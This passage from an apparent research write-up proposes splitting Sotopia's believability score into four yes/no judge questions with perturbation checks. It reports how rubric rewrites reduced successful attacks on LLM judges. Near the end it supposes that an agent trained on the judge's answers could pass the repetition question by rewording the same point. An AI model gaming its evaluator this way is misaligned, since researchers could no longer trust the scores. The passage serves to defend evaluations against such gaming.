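Two changes to the rubrics helped somewhat. Removing criteria that didn't match human preferences raised the judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6% (chance is 50%). Rewriting criteria to block known tricks reduced the share of successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement between judges.

These methods suggest a way to divide Sotopia's believability score into the questions below, each covering one behaviour from the original rubric. The last column describes a change that should not affect the answer, to test whether the judge is responding to something other than that behaviour.

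| Question for the judge | When to answer "not applicable" | Change that should not affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent confuse itself with its partner? | Never | The agent becomes rude |
| Does it repeat what either person said for no reason? | It speaks only once, at the start | It acts against its profile |
| Is it too polite for this relationship? | It says nothing | It fails to reach its goal |
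| Does it act against a trait in its profile? | Nothing in the episode tests a trait | Its sentences become clumsy |

An agent that played the blunt William as calm and charming would fail only the question about his profile. An agent that played him accurately but kept saying he was cold would fail only the question about repetition. Two raters could then report the same faults even if they disagreed about which agent was more believable overall.

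The "not applicable" option prevents an agent from getting credit for staying in character when nothing tested its character. If many episodes got this answer, researchers would know they needed different scenarios. The judge should also name the trait and quote the line that contradicts it, so a person can check the answer.

The judge should answer each question in a separate request, because this reduced the halo effect in most of the models Sunkavalli tested. Scoring one agent's believability across 140 episodes would then take 560 requests instead of 140. But separate requests don't guarantee correct answers. A human reviewer rejected about one in six of the yes-or-no decisions checked in Goel and Zhu's believability checklist.

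Researchers would therefore need people to answer the same four questions for a sample of episodes, and they should do this again after training an agent on the answers. An agent could learn to pass the repetition question by rewording the same point each time. Researchers could check for this in advance with Roy and colleagues' attack test, by having a model write such a conversation and seeing whether the judge detects the repetition.
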